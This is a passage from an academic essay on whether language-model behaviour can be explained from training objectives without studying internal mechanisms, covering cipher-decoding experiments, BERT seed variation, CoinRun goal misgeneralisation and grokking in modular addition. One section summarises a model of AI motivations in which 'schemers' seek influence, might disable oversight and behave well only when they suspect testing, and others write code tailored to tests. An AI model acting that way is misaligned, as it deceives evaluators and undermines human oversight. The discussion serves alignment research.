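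A prediction claim requires more, because it extends a finding to new conditions. Howick and Aronson describe four difficulties with using knowledge of mechanisms to do this in medicine. Our understanding of mechanisms is often incomplete, what researchers learn in a laboratory may not hold outside it, and mechanisms can behave paradoxically. The fourth difficulty is the "extrapolator's circle", in which researchers may have to study a new population to know that a mechanism works the same way there, and so no longer need to extrapolate. AI researchers are somewhat better placed, since they can examine the same model that a company will release, but they still have to show that a circuit they traced on some prompts also operates on others.

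### "Why is it there?" and "How does it work?"

Biologists are used to explaining one behaviour in two ways. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had begun to fly south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes, in his terms, were that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate and that a cold air mass arrived that day. The ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so their ancestors evolved a disposition to leave. The two explanations are compatible, and biologists worked out much about the ultimate causes of migration before they understood its physiology.

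The same division seems to apply to language models. Saying that tests reward guessing explains why the behaviour exists, while describing a circuit explains how it works. If the questions are separate, it is unfair to reject an answer to one for not answering the other.

This is a good defence of claims about where a behaviour came from, but it is also a reason to distrust claims that the origin shows there is no real belief or goal behind the behaviour. Parents' love for their children presumably evolved because it helped children to survive, but it does not follow that parents do not really love them. Likewise, training can explain why a model has a behaviour without settling whether the model produces it through a belief or a goal.

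The two questions are also less independent for a network than for a warbler. In 1963, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about behaviour: what triggers and controls it, how it helps the animal to survive, how it evolved, and how it develops during the animal's life. Training partly resembles evolution, but it is also the development of an individual. The gradient at each step depends on the network's current weights, so what the network learns next depends partly on how it works now. For example, a base model that can already imitate a flatterer may need only a little training on ratings to start flattering users. A full answer to "why is it there?" then includes facts about the mechanism earlier in training.

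### When many paths lead to one outcome

Elliott Sober's account of equilibrium explanation offers a stronger reason to leave out the details. In *Equilibrium explanation*, Sober (1983) contrasts showing how an event came about with showing that it would have come about under any of several causal histories. Potochnik, in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, gives the example of a cup of coffee that is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit because it has been in a 70-degree office for hours. The coffee's original temperature and the way it lost heat make no difference. Sober regards such explanations as different from causal ones, but Potochnik notes that Woodward counts them as causal, since changing the room's temperature would change the coffee's.

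Sober's main example is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population has 100 males and 200 females, which together produce 600 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males have six offspring on average and females have three. Parents who produce more sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and sons will become more common until the advantage disappears. The same reasoning applies in reverse if females are rarer. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, gives a general formula for the share of sons at equilibrium:

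$$r = \frac{C_2}{C_1 + C_2}$$

Here C₁ is the average cost to the parents of raising a son, and C₂ is the average cost of raising a daughter. The value of *r* is one half if the costs are equal and one third if a son costs twice as much. The formula has no term for the initial ratio or for genes. In a later textbook, Sober points out that Fisher had no evidence of genes for sex ratio, and that discovering the genetic mechanism does not seem to be strictly necessary for such an explanation.

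For this argument to carry over to gradient descent, training would have to meet several conditions.

- It must converge, meaning that it continues until further updates would hardly change the behaviour. If developers stop earlier, for instance because they have used up their computing budget, the result may depend on where the network started, much as the temperature of half-cooled coffee does.
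- Its result must be stable across random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the data.
- The runs must agree on the behaviour we want to explain. It is not enough that they reach the same loss, as the two rules for choosing a verb show.

The birthday forecast by Kalai and colleagues comes close to meeting these conditions. It covers any model that fits the distribution of the text well enough, however the model came to fit it. Most accounts of what a reward "must have" produced lack a comparable argument that training would produce the same result from different starting points.

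A network also differs from a population under selection. Fisher's model needs parents who differ in the mix of sons and daughters they produce, and selection changes how common each type is. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single set of weights, so no rival network can replace one that settles on a poor procedure. Fisher's ratio is also stable because the rarer sex has an advantage, which pushes the population back towards equality. An ordinary loss on fixed data has no such corrective effect, and training may end at any of many different settings of the weights. Reinforcement learning is somewhat more like selection, but the responses that compete for reward still come from one network. Selection among whole networks occurs when developers train several versions and release the best.

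Rice emphasises that an optimality explanation must show both which behaviour would be best and why we should expect the system to reach that optimum. He describes G. A. Parker's model of how long dung flies mate, in which a male who continues fertilises more eggs but has less time to find other females. The model gives an optimum of 41 minutes, and the observed average is 36. Even with this good fit, the model explains the flies' behaviour only if natural selection favours males who fertilise eggs at a higher rate and nothing else prevents the population from reaching the optimum. Likewise, a proof that guessing earns the most marks explains why models guess only when combined with reasons to expect training to make them guess.

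Philosophers disagree about whether adding the mechanism would improve an equilibrium explanation. Michael Strevens holds that a model that treats mechanisms as black boxes gives at best a partial explanation. Rice replies that adding the details of one system can make the explanation worse, because it then no longer applies to other systems that reach the same outcome in different ways. Both seem right, but about different questions. The details of one circuit can help explain why one model invents a date for a particular name, but they are a distraction if we ask why language models in general invent birthdays.

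### Laws of training

Some researchers hope to replace informal accounts of training with laws. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory they call learning mechanics is emerging. It would describe how data, architecture and the learning rule shape the way a network's weights change during training. It would mostly predict averages and other coarse statistics, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule.

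Proponents cite five growing bodies of work. Some researchers study simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly, and others study limiting cases such as infinitely wide networks. A third group looks for simple empirical laws, including scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size and the amount of training data. A fourth separates out the effects of settings such as the step size, and a fifth studies patterns that recur across very different networks. Scaling laws are a clear success for prediction without knowledge of a network's internal circuits, since developers already use them to decide how to allocate their computing budget.

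However, the loss is averaged over a lot of text, and two models with the same loss may differ in how much they flatter users. Simon and colleagues want a theory that also covers the network's hidden representations and final weights. They expect it to support interpretability research, much as physics supports biology, not to replace the study of mechanisms. If the theory succeeds, it may show when training reliably leads to one outcome, which an equilibrium explanation requires, but it would do this partly by predicting the internal representations.

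### Predicting motives from selection

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris try to predict a model's motivations, which seem to be internal, from what training selects for. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains how the approach works. The unit of analysis is a "cognitive pattern", a pattern of computation that can drive the model's actions. The method is to graph the consequences those actions could have in training. For example, code that passes a test earns a reward, which strengthens the pattern that produced the code, and that pattern can then influence what the model does after release. The patterns to expect are those whose actions do most to get them selected.

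The follow-up describes three kinds of pattern that would do well by this standard:

- Fitness-seekers want influence after release for its own sake, or want something close to it in the chain of causes, such as reward.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal and want influence as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to pay off in training, such as agreeing with the user or writing code tailored to the test cases.

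This improves on reading a goal directly off the reward, because it makes explicit what the candidates are and how training could select each one. It also gives some guidance without internal evidence, since a motive that regularly reduced the model's reward would be unlikely to survive. But all three patterns lead to the same behaviour in training, whatever training selects for most, and could lead to very different behaviour after release. A schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently. We therefore cannot tell from the selection model alone which of the three we have.

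Behavioural tests might separate the candidates, as with Turner's distinction between an agent that wants pizza and one that wants reward. They would be least reliable for schemers, which would have a reason to behave well whenever they thought they were being tested. The follow-up also warns that the selection model leaves out a model's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of its motivations.

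### Explaining the task before the parts

In cognitive science, the usual defence of explaining behaviour without the mechanism comes from David Marr's *Vision* (1982). Marr separated a system's function, which he called the computational level, from the method it uses and its physical implementation. His example was a cash register. We can understand why it adds prices without opening it. The bill should not depend on the order in which the shopper presents the goods, and buying nothing should cost nothing.

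In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), John Anderson turned this idea into a method he called rational analysis. The researcher specifies the system's goal and environment, works out what behaviour would be best, and compares this with what the system does. Anderson and Lael Schooler used the method to study forgetting. They found that the longer a word had been absent from *New York Times* headlines, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and that this decline resembled the way people forget. A memory that makes recent items easiest to recall is therefore well suited to such an environment, whatever mechanism the brain uses. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues have used similar reasoning to predict language models' errors from the task of next-word prediction.

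The method is weaker when the system is far from optimal or when researchers are wrong about what problem it solves. Engineers designed cash registers to add, but a language model's training may have produced something that only approximates a rule of grammar on familiar text. The training objective therefore gives researchers a hypothesis about the computational level, which they still have to confirm with behavioural or internal evidence. Marr thought a complete understanding required all three levels.

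Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers should start with behaviour because findings about a model's internals are too fragile to identify its beliefs, desires or intentions. A probe that seems to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true might instead detect whether experts widely believe it, since the labels "true" and "believed by experts" agree on most examples. In research on a model trained on Othello games, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

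Even a reliable probe might not distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating something as true for practical purposes. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent throughout a trial without believing it. Either state can guide what someone says and be consistent with their other commitments. Friedman and Duede point out that philosophers tell the two apart by changing the context, since acceptance varies with the practical stakes and belief should not. Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes can make a distinction this fine.

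They draw a comparison with neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that studying an ostrich feather in isolation would not lead anyone to discover flight. The same article discusses weakly electric fish, which adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming one another. Researchers had mapped this response using signals that covered the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that such signals were mainly for communication and that prey produced narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

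For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the conversation (the prompts, the tools the model can use, and how much earlier text it can see) as well as the model's training and standing instructions. This is good advice for anyone who makes a prediction claim. It also weakens the demand for internal evidence in disputes about belief, but it doesn't help a debunker who cites only the training. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can yield important results. They also acknowledge a problem with their own approach, since a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. More varied conversations will help only if the model does not recognise them as tests.

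## Predictions from next-word prediction tested on behaviour alone

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest attempt to explain language models from their objective without examining their weights or activations. Autoregression is another name for next-word prediction, and the "embers" are habits that it should leave in a model even when people use the model for something else. McCoy and his colleagues reasoned from the models' training task and training text, which they compare to studying "the factory in which the box was produced". They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but the argument and the experimental design still matter.

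The running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Moving every letter back by the same number of places decodes any message, whatever the shift. A person who had mastered this method should therefore find an odd sentence no harder to decode than an ordinary one, but the prediction was that language models would do worse on the odd sentence.

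### Why likely answers should be easier

A model trained on next-word prediction should favour the output that is most probable given the input. Bayes' rule breaks this probability into parts:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) = \frac{P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})}{P(\text{input})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate output, so the best candidate has the largest product P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate accounts for the input. The second, the prior, measures how common the candidate is as text.

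The prior should make no difference in decoding a cipher. Only one message produces a given coded text, so every other message has a likelihood of zero, and its prior times its likelihood is zero however common it is. But a trained network has probably not estimated the likelihoods perfectly. If it gives a wrong answer a likelihood above zero, a high enough prior can make that answer score higher than the right one.

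As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a coded message decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and that the model assigns likelihoods of 0.9 to "owl" and 0.1 to "own". Suppose also that the sentence ending in "own" is 20 times as probable in ordinary text as the one ending in "owl". Multiplying each likelihood by the relative probability of its sentence gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "owl" and 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 for "own", so the model wrongly outputs "own". If the model decoded the cipher more accurately, with likelihoods of 0.99 and 0.01, the products would be 0.99 and 0.2, and it would correctly output "owl". The effect should therefore shrink as a model gets better at a task.

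McCoy and colleagues expect a model's errors to resemble those of a system that computes a likelihood and a prior, but they do not claim that the model computes them. Their analysis is therefore at the computational level in Marr's sense. The derivation also assumes that the network has learned the cipher imperfectly, a premise that does not come from the objective.

They also predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in Internet text than on equally complex rare tasks, because models have seen more examples of the common ones. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less often, because it makes a difference only when the model needs experience with that particular input.

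### The tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The study used eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve whatever the words are. The researchers made three sets of sentences that differed in probability, starting with 100 sentences from the news service Global Voices. For the second set, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length that kept each sentence grammatical. For the third, they shuffled all but the first and last words of each sentence in the second set. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". For the cipher, they checked that the answers differed in probability across the three sets but the inputs were similarly probable. GPT-4 also spelled 99.9% of a sample of single-token words correctly, so ignorance of the letters inside tokens is unlikely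 to explain its errors.

| What varied | Task | GPT-4 accuracy, more common or probable version | GPT-4 accuracy, less common or probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Probability of the answer | Putting a reversed list of words in order | 97% | 53% |
| Probability of the answer | Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Frequency of the task | Writing different variants of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
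| Frequency of the task | Sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order | 80% | 32% |
| Frequency of the task | Joining the first or the second letters of words | 76% | 3% |
| Probability of the input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay". The variants in the table differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel, so the gap between them is hard to attribute to difficulty.

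Sorting numbers serves as a control for whether reverse alphabetical order is harder simply because it is reversed. The phrases "ascending order" and "descending order" are about equally common in web text, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways, with 82% accuracy for ascending order and 80% for descending.

In the most demanding test, the researchers predicted which wrong answers the models would give. They changed one word in each ordinary sentence to an implausible word with similar spelling, as in the "owl" example, and encoded the result in rot-13. Both models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4 did answer "own" for "owl", and it turned "collaborate with otters" into "collaborate with others". With a shift of 10, a cipher it could barely decode, some of its answers were almost unrelated to the message. One was the opening of Hamlet's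 "To be or not to be" speech, as expected if a model with almost no usable likelihood relied on the prior.

GPT-4's results only partly fitted the prediction. It decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, which is consistent with that cipher's rarity. However, it did worse on rot-13 than on shifts of 1 and 3, although rot-13 is by far the most common of the three in the web text the researchers counted. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents from that text. That may be true, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

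Input probability mattered little in most tasks, as predicted. Birthdays, which a model cannot work out from a name, were the large exception. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned. This fits the statistical theory of hallucination from Kalai and colleagues, which also ties errors about birthdays to how often the facts appear.

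### Models that write out their reasoning

The effect persisted when GPT-4 was prompted to write intermediate steps before its answer (chain-of-thought prompting), even though decoding one letter at a time leaves little to guess. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on seven-letter strings, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", with all 25 shifts. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the probability of the answer.

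They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each of several factors changes the chance of a correct answer. The probability of the answer and the frequency of the shift in web text both had significant effects. So did the number of places the model had to move each letter by the shorter route, forwards or backwards. A shift of 25 is easy to decode by moving each letter forward by one, and GPT-4's accuracy recovered at the highest shifts.

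GPT-4's written steps show that its bias toward likely outputs introduced some errors in the final answer and corrected others made earlier. With a shift of 4, it wrote the correct letters for 26 of 100 likely words but then gave the wrong final answer for 7 of those. For the least likely strings, it wrote the correct letters for 21 of 100 but then gave the wrong final answer for 14 of those. It also gave the right final answer after writing incorrect letters for 34 likely words, compared with one unlikely string.

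o1 was a harder case for the theory, because OpenAI had also trained it to solve reasoning problems through reinforcement learning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that a preview version of o1 decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. Task frequency mattered much less than it had for earlier models. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare tasks, though its scores were often too high to reveal a difference. But when the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with "i", o1 did better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

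The length of o1's hidden reasoning gave another measure of difficulty. The model was almost equally accurate at joining the first letters of words (100%) and the second letters (99.9%), but it used far more tokens on the second letters.

Later results suggest that the effect of task frequency has weakened, but they provide less evidence about the effect of answer probability. *Strategy-Induct*, a 2026 paper on generating better instructions for models, reports that its method improved cipher accuracy most on the less common shifts, so a better prompt can partly offset the disadvantage of a less common task. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters with 80.3% accuracy when they did not reason first and 99.3% with high reasoning effort. The test used only five items, and two Claude models made no errors in either condition,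 so their results cannot show which errors are more common.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o decoded "udnler coptzh", with a shift of 3, as "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is correct, but the first should be "rakibo", so the model replaced a nonsense word with an English one. The theory predicts this kind of error, though one example from a 2024 model is weak evidence. To find out how much of the effect remains in the strongest models of 2026, researchers would need to compare likely and unlikely answers on tasks hard enough for those models to make mistakes.

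### Objective, data or architecture

The 2023 study is a good answer to critics of training-based explanations who argue that next-token training is compatible with any output and therefore predicts nothing. Its predictions specified the direction of the effect on tasks where probability should be irrelevant, and most of them held. The predictions could also fail, and one did in two of the counting experiments, where the models did slightly better on the less probable inputs.

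McCoy and colleagues predict only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models cannot do the harder ones. They say that perfect scores in some settings would not refute this prediction. That is reasonable, because a perfect score doesn't show which mistakes a model is prone to. A model that made many mistakes, equally often on likely and unlikely answers, would count against the prediction.

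The o1 study was a weaker test of the approach. The researchers thought beforehand that training for reasoning might remove the effects, or that training on next-word prediction might preserve them, so they could have explained either result by citing one of the two kinds of training. A stricter test would require predicting in advance how much of the effect should remain after a given amount of training for reasoning.

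It is also unclear how much of the predictions' success is due to the training objective. The predictions rest on the task of next-word prediction, the Internet text that supplies the examples, and the neural network that learns from them. The models tested had all three in common, so the experiments could not separate their effects. The effect of task frequency may have little to do with next-word prediction, since neural networks generally do better on tasks with more training examples. A network trained to fill in missing words in the same text might also decode rot-13 better than rot-2.

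The preference for likely answers is also not unique to next-word predictors. McCoy and colleagues expect that people would often make the "owl" mistake too. They cite an experiment in which people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the mother gave the candle to the daughter. Any system that combines uncertain evidence with knowledge of what is usual may make such errors.

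In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings and asked which shift had produced them. No answer was better supported than any other, so the models' choices revealed their priors. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 concentrated their answers on a few shifts, most of them low, while Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its answers more widely and gave more weight to high shifts. All three models were trained partly on next-word prediction, so that objective alone does not determine a model's prior.

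Researchers could separate the causes by changing one at a time. They could train two networks on the same text with different objectives, or keep the objective and add many examples of rot-2 to the text. If accuracy on rot-2 then rose to match accuracy on rot-13, that would be good evidence for an origin claim about the data. A correlation between accuracy and how often a cipher appears on the web is weaker evidence, particularly when researchers have to estimate that frequency from a different collection of text.

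### Several mechanisms behind the same errors

Even if next-word prediction is the cause, at least three mechanisms could make GPT-4 better at decoding likely sentences.

- The network might weigh the coded letters against its expectations about ordinary text as it chooses each word.
- It might have memorised the coded forms of common words and have to guess at the others.
- It might decode the letters correctly and then replace the result with a more familiar word.

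Behavioural tests can help distinguish these two mechanisms. If the model relies on memorised words, it should have trouble with a rare word even when the rest of the sentence makes that word easy to guess. If it replaces unfamiliar results, its errors should be concentrated on words that are spelled like a common word. GPT-4 sometimes wrote the right letters and then the wrong answer, which looks like replacement. But Prabhakar and colleagues found that correct answers followed incorrect letters more often for rot-13 than for a shift of 4, and they suggest that GPT-4 had a second, memorised route from the coded word to the answer. GPT-4 may therefore use both mechanisms. This evidence is available only when a model writes out its steps.

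A user deciding which answers to check does not need to know which of the three mechanisms causes the errors, because all three make unlikely answers less reliable. A developer who wants to fix the errors has more reason to find out, because more examples of coded text might help a model that relies on memorised words but do little for one that already decodes the letters correctly and then changes them.

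When Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 an equivalent problem with numbers in place of letters, its accuracy was nearly perfect. It could carry out the necessary steps, yet it still got many of the words wrong. The results therefore also give little support to the debunking claim that a model which makes such errors has no real procedure for the task.

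## Networks with the same objective and different mechanisms

GPT-4's mistakes on ciphers are consistent with several mechanisms. Outside researchers cannot retrain GPT-4 to see whether a second run would learn the same mechanism, but they can do this with smaller networks. The classic experiments, from 2019 to 2023, used networks that are tiny by today's standards. Later work has supported some of their conclusions and disputed others.

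### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. The copies differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

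On new examples of the usual kind, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of examples for which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, which would mean that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the worst copy was right 0% of the time and the best 66%, while guessing would give 50%. Someone who predicted from the training that a copy would always follow the shortcut would have been right about some copies and wrong about others, and could not have used the usual test to find out which.

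Other behaviours hardly varied with the random seed. No copy scored above 4% on pairs such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor", so a researcher who had tested a few copies could have predicted how the others would score. Repeating the training can therefore show which predictions the training supports, even if nobody examines the networks' internals.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the runs diverged because many settings of the weights give an equally low loss, so small chance differences decide where training ends up. Consistent with this, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that coped with the reordered sentences and the copies that failed lie in separate basins, or regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Because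 all the copies started from BERT's pretrained weights, the experiment may understate how much two models trained entirely from scratch would differ. Developers are unlikely to train a frontier model a hundred times to measure this.

### One reward, two goals

A reward, like a set of labelled sentences, can fail to determine which rule a network learns. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Both "reach the coin" and "go right" would earn full reward on those levels. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

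An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes collect it, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a follow-up experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the altered levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Unlike the copies of BERT, the CoinRun agents behaved consistently across random seeds, so chance does not explain why they learned "go right" rather than "reach the coin". The reward does not explain it either, because it did not favour one goal over the other during training. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler for them than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. A developer who knew the levels and the reward could have foreseen that the goal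 was ambiguous, but would also have needed to know what this kind of network learns easily to predict which goal the agent would pursue.

The agents might have learned to head for the wall at the end of each level rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. Training also used a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given position and so guides what the agent learns. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, so the agent and the critic had generalised differently from the same reward.

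When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, reported that an agent could handle coins anywhere in a level after training on levels where they appeared throughout the last fifth. These results are good evidence for the origin claim that the coin's fixed position caused the failure, and the researchers obtained them without knowing how the agent's network chose its moves.

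### Addition on a clock

The differences in the copies of BERT and the CoinRun agents became visible when conditions changed. Two networks that give the same answer to every question are a harder case for anyone who infers the mechanism from the training. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. They examined its weights and found that it had learned an algorithm that treats each number as an angle. The algorithm uses several frequencies *k*, each with step size $w_k = 2\pi k/P$, where *P* = 113 is the modulus.

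1. The network turns the inputs *a* and *b* into two angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, and represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines them to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes a score that is highest when *c* is the correct sum:

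$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos w_k c + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin w_k c$$

4. It adds the scores from the different frequencies and picks the answer with the largest total.

To compute 8 + 6 on a twelve-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour counts as 30 degrees, so the inputs become 240 and 180 degrees. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87, which together identify an angle of 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score nearly as high, at 0.87. Adding a second frequency, *k* = 5, widens the gap.

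| Candidate answer | Score from *k* = 1 | Score from *k* = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Nanda and colleagues found strong evidence that their network relied on five frequencies. Removing any one of them from its outputs greatly increased the loss, whereas removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

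They also followed the network through training and saw grokking, a late jump in performance on new examples. The network had memorised its training pairs by about the 1,400th pass through the data. Its losses on both training pairs and new ones then stayed flat for 8,000 passes. But removing the five frequencies from its outputs raised its loss on the training pairs more and more over this period, so the network was coming to depend on the trigonometric method for answers it had previously memorised. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that.

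The network therefore gave the same correct answers to the training pairs while the mechanism behind them changed. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, probably favoured the change because the trigonometric solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok. An explanation that cited only the goal of predicting the right sum would leave out this influence on the mechanism.

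### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and reported a second algorithm. They called the method above the Clock. It has to multiply functions of the two inputs, which a transformer can do through attention, the component that controls how much each position in the text draws on the others. They fixed the attention in some networks so that it could not perform this multiplication, and those networks still learned to add perfectly.

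The new method, the Pizza, also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 and 6 sum to 2, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 7. The pairs 7 + 7, 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 also sum to 2, and the midpoints of all these pairs lie on one line through the centre, from 1 to 7. Each sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which its simple units can easily compute.

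The two methods give a candidate answer *c* different scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos w_k(a+b-c) \qquad\quad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos \frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. For 8 and 6 it is 0.87. For 1 and 7, which lie opposite each other, it is 0, so every answer gets the same score and the method fails. The trained network still answered correctly because it used several circles with the numbers in different orders. With only one circle left, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%.

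Two networks with perfect accuracy could therefore differ in how strongly they favoured the right answer, and Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell them apart. When they isolated one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the supposed Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Networks tended towards the Clock when attention played a large part and towards the Pizza when it played a small one. The boundary was fairly sharp and shifted as the networks got wider. Some networks learned other solutions. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles by a strict measure, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes a circular arrangement as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

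Two papers from 2025 argue that the Clock and the Pizza are more alike than they seemed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, claim that both are versions of a single, more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us find a number on a twelve-hour clock from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, 2 is the only number on the clock that leaves a remainder of 2 both times. In the networks, each unit narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its own circle, and the correct answer is where the groups overlap.

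Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally. They took trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and compared groups of units that respond to the same frequency. In the first layer after attention, the supposed Clock network had the same disc of summed points as the Pizza network. They report the same result across hundreds of circuits.

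If they are right, the best-known example of one task with two algorithms is one algorithm with variations. But not all the networks are alike. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, arranged them on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, instead of a disc. The number of mechanisms depends partly on how finely we describe them. Memorising the training pairs and computing their sums differ on any reasonable description, because only computing the sums works for new pairs.

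### One picture and two networks

A researcher can check every possible input in modular addition. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines small networks whose behaviour can also be checked in full. Each network draws a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour, so the picture is a complete record of what the network does. Researchers can also draw each internal unit as a picture, which makes it easy to see how the network builds the final image.

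One of the networks Kumar and colleagues studied draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing ones they liked. The researchers trained another network by gradient descent to produce the same skull. The bred network largely keeps independent features of the picture separate and computes each feature once. The trained network splits the same information into redundant pieces that interfere with one another. They compare the trained network to spaghetti code, software so tangled that changing one part breaks others.

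The comparison shows that even complete knowledge of a network's behaviour may not reveal how the network is organised. It does not show that one objective led to two mechanisms, because the two networks had different training histories. When the researchers changed a weight in the bred network, the skull tended to vary in a coherent way, which rarely happened in the trained network. Either network is adequate for producing the picture, but anyone who plans to edit or retrain one has a reason to examine its internal mechanism. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are disorganised in the same way as the trained network, although a network that draws one skull is weak evidence about them.

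### Tasks that narrow the choice

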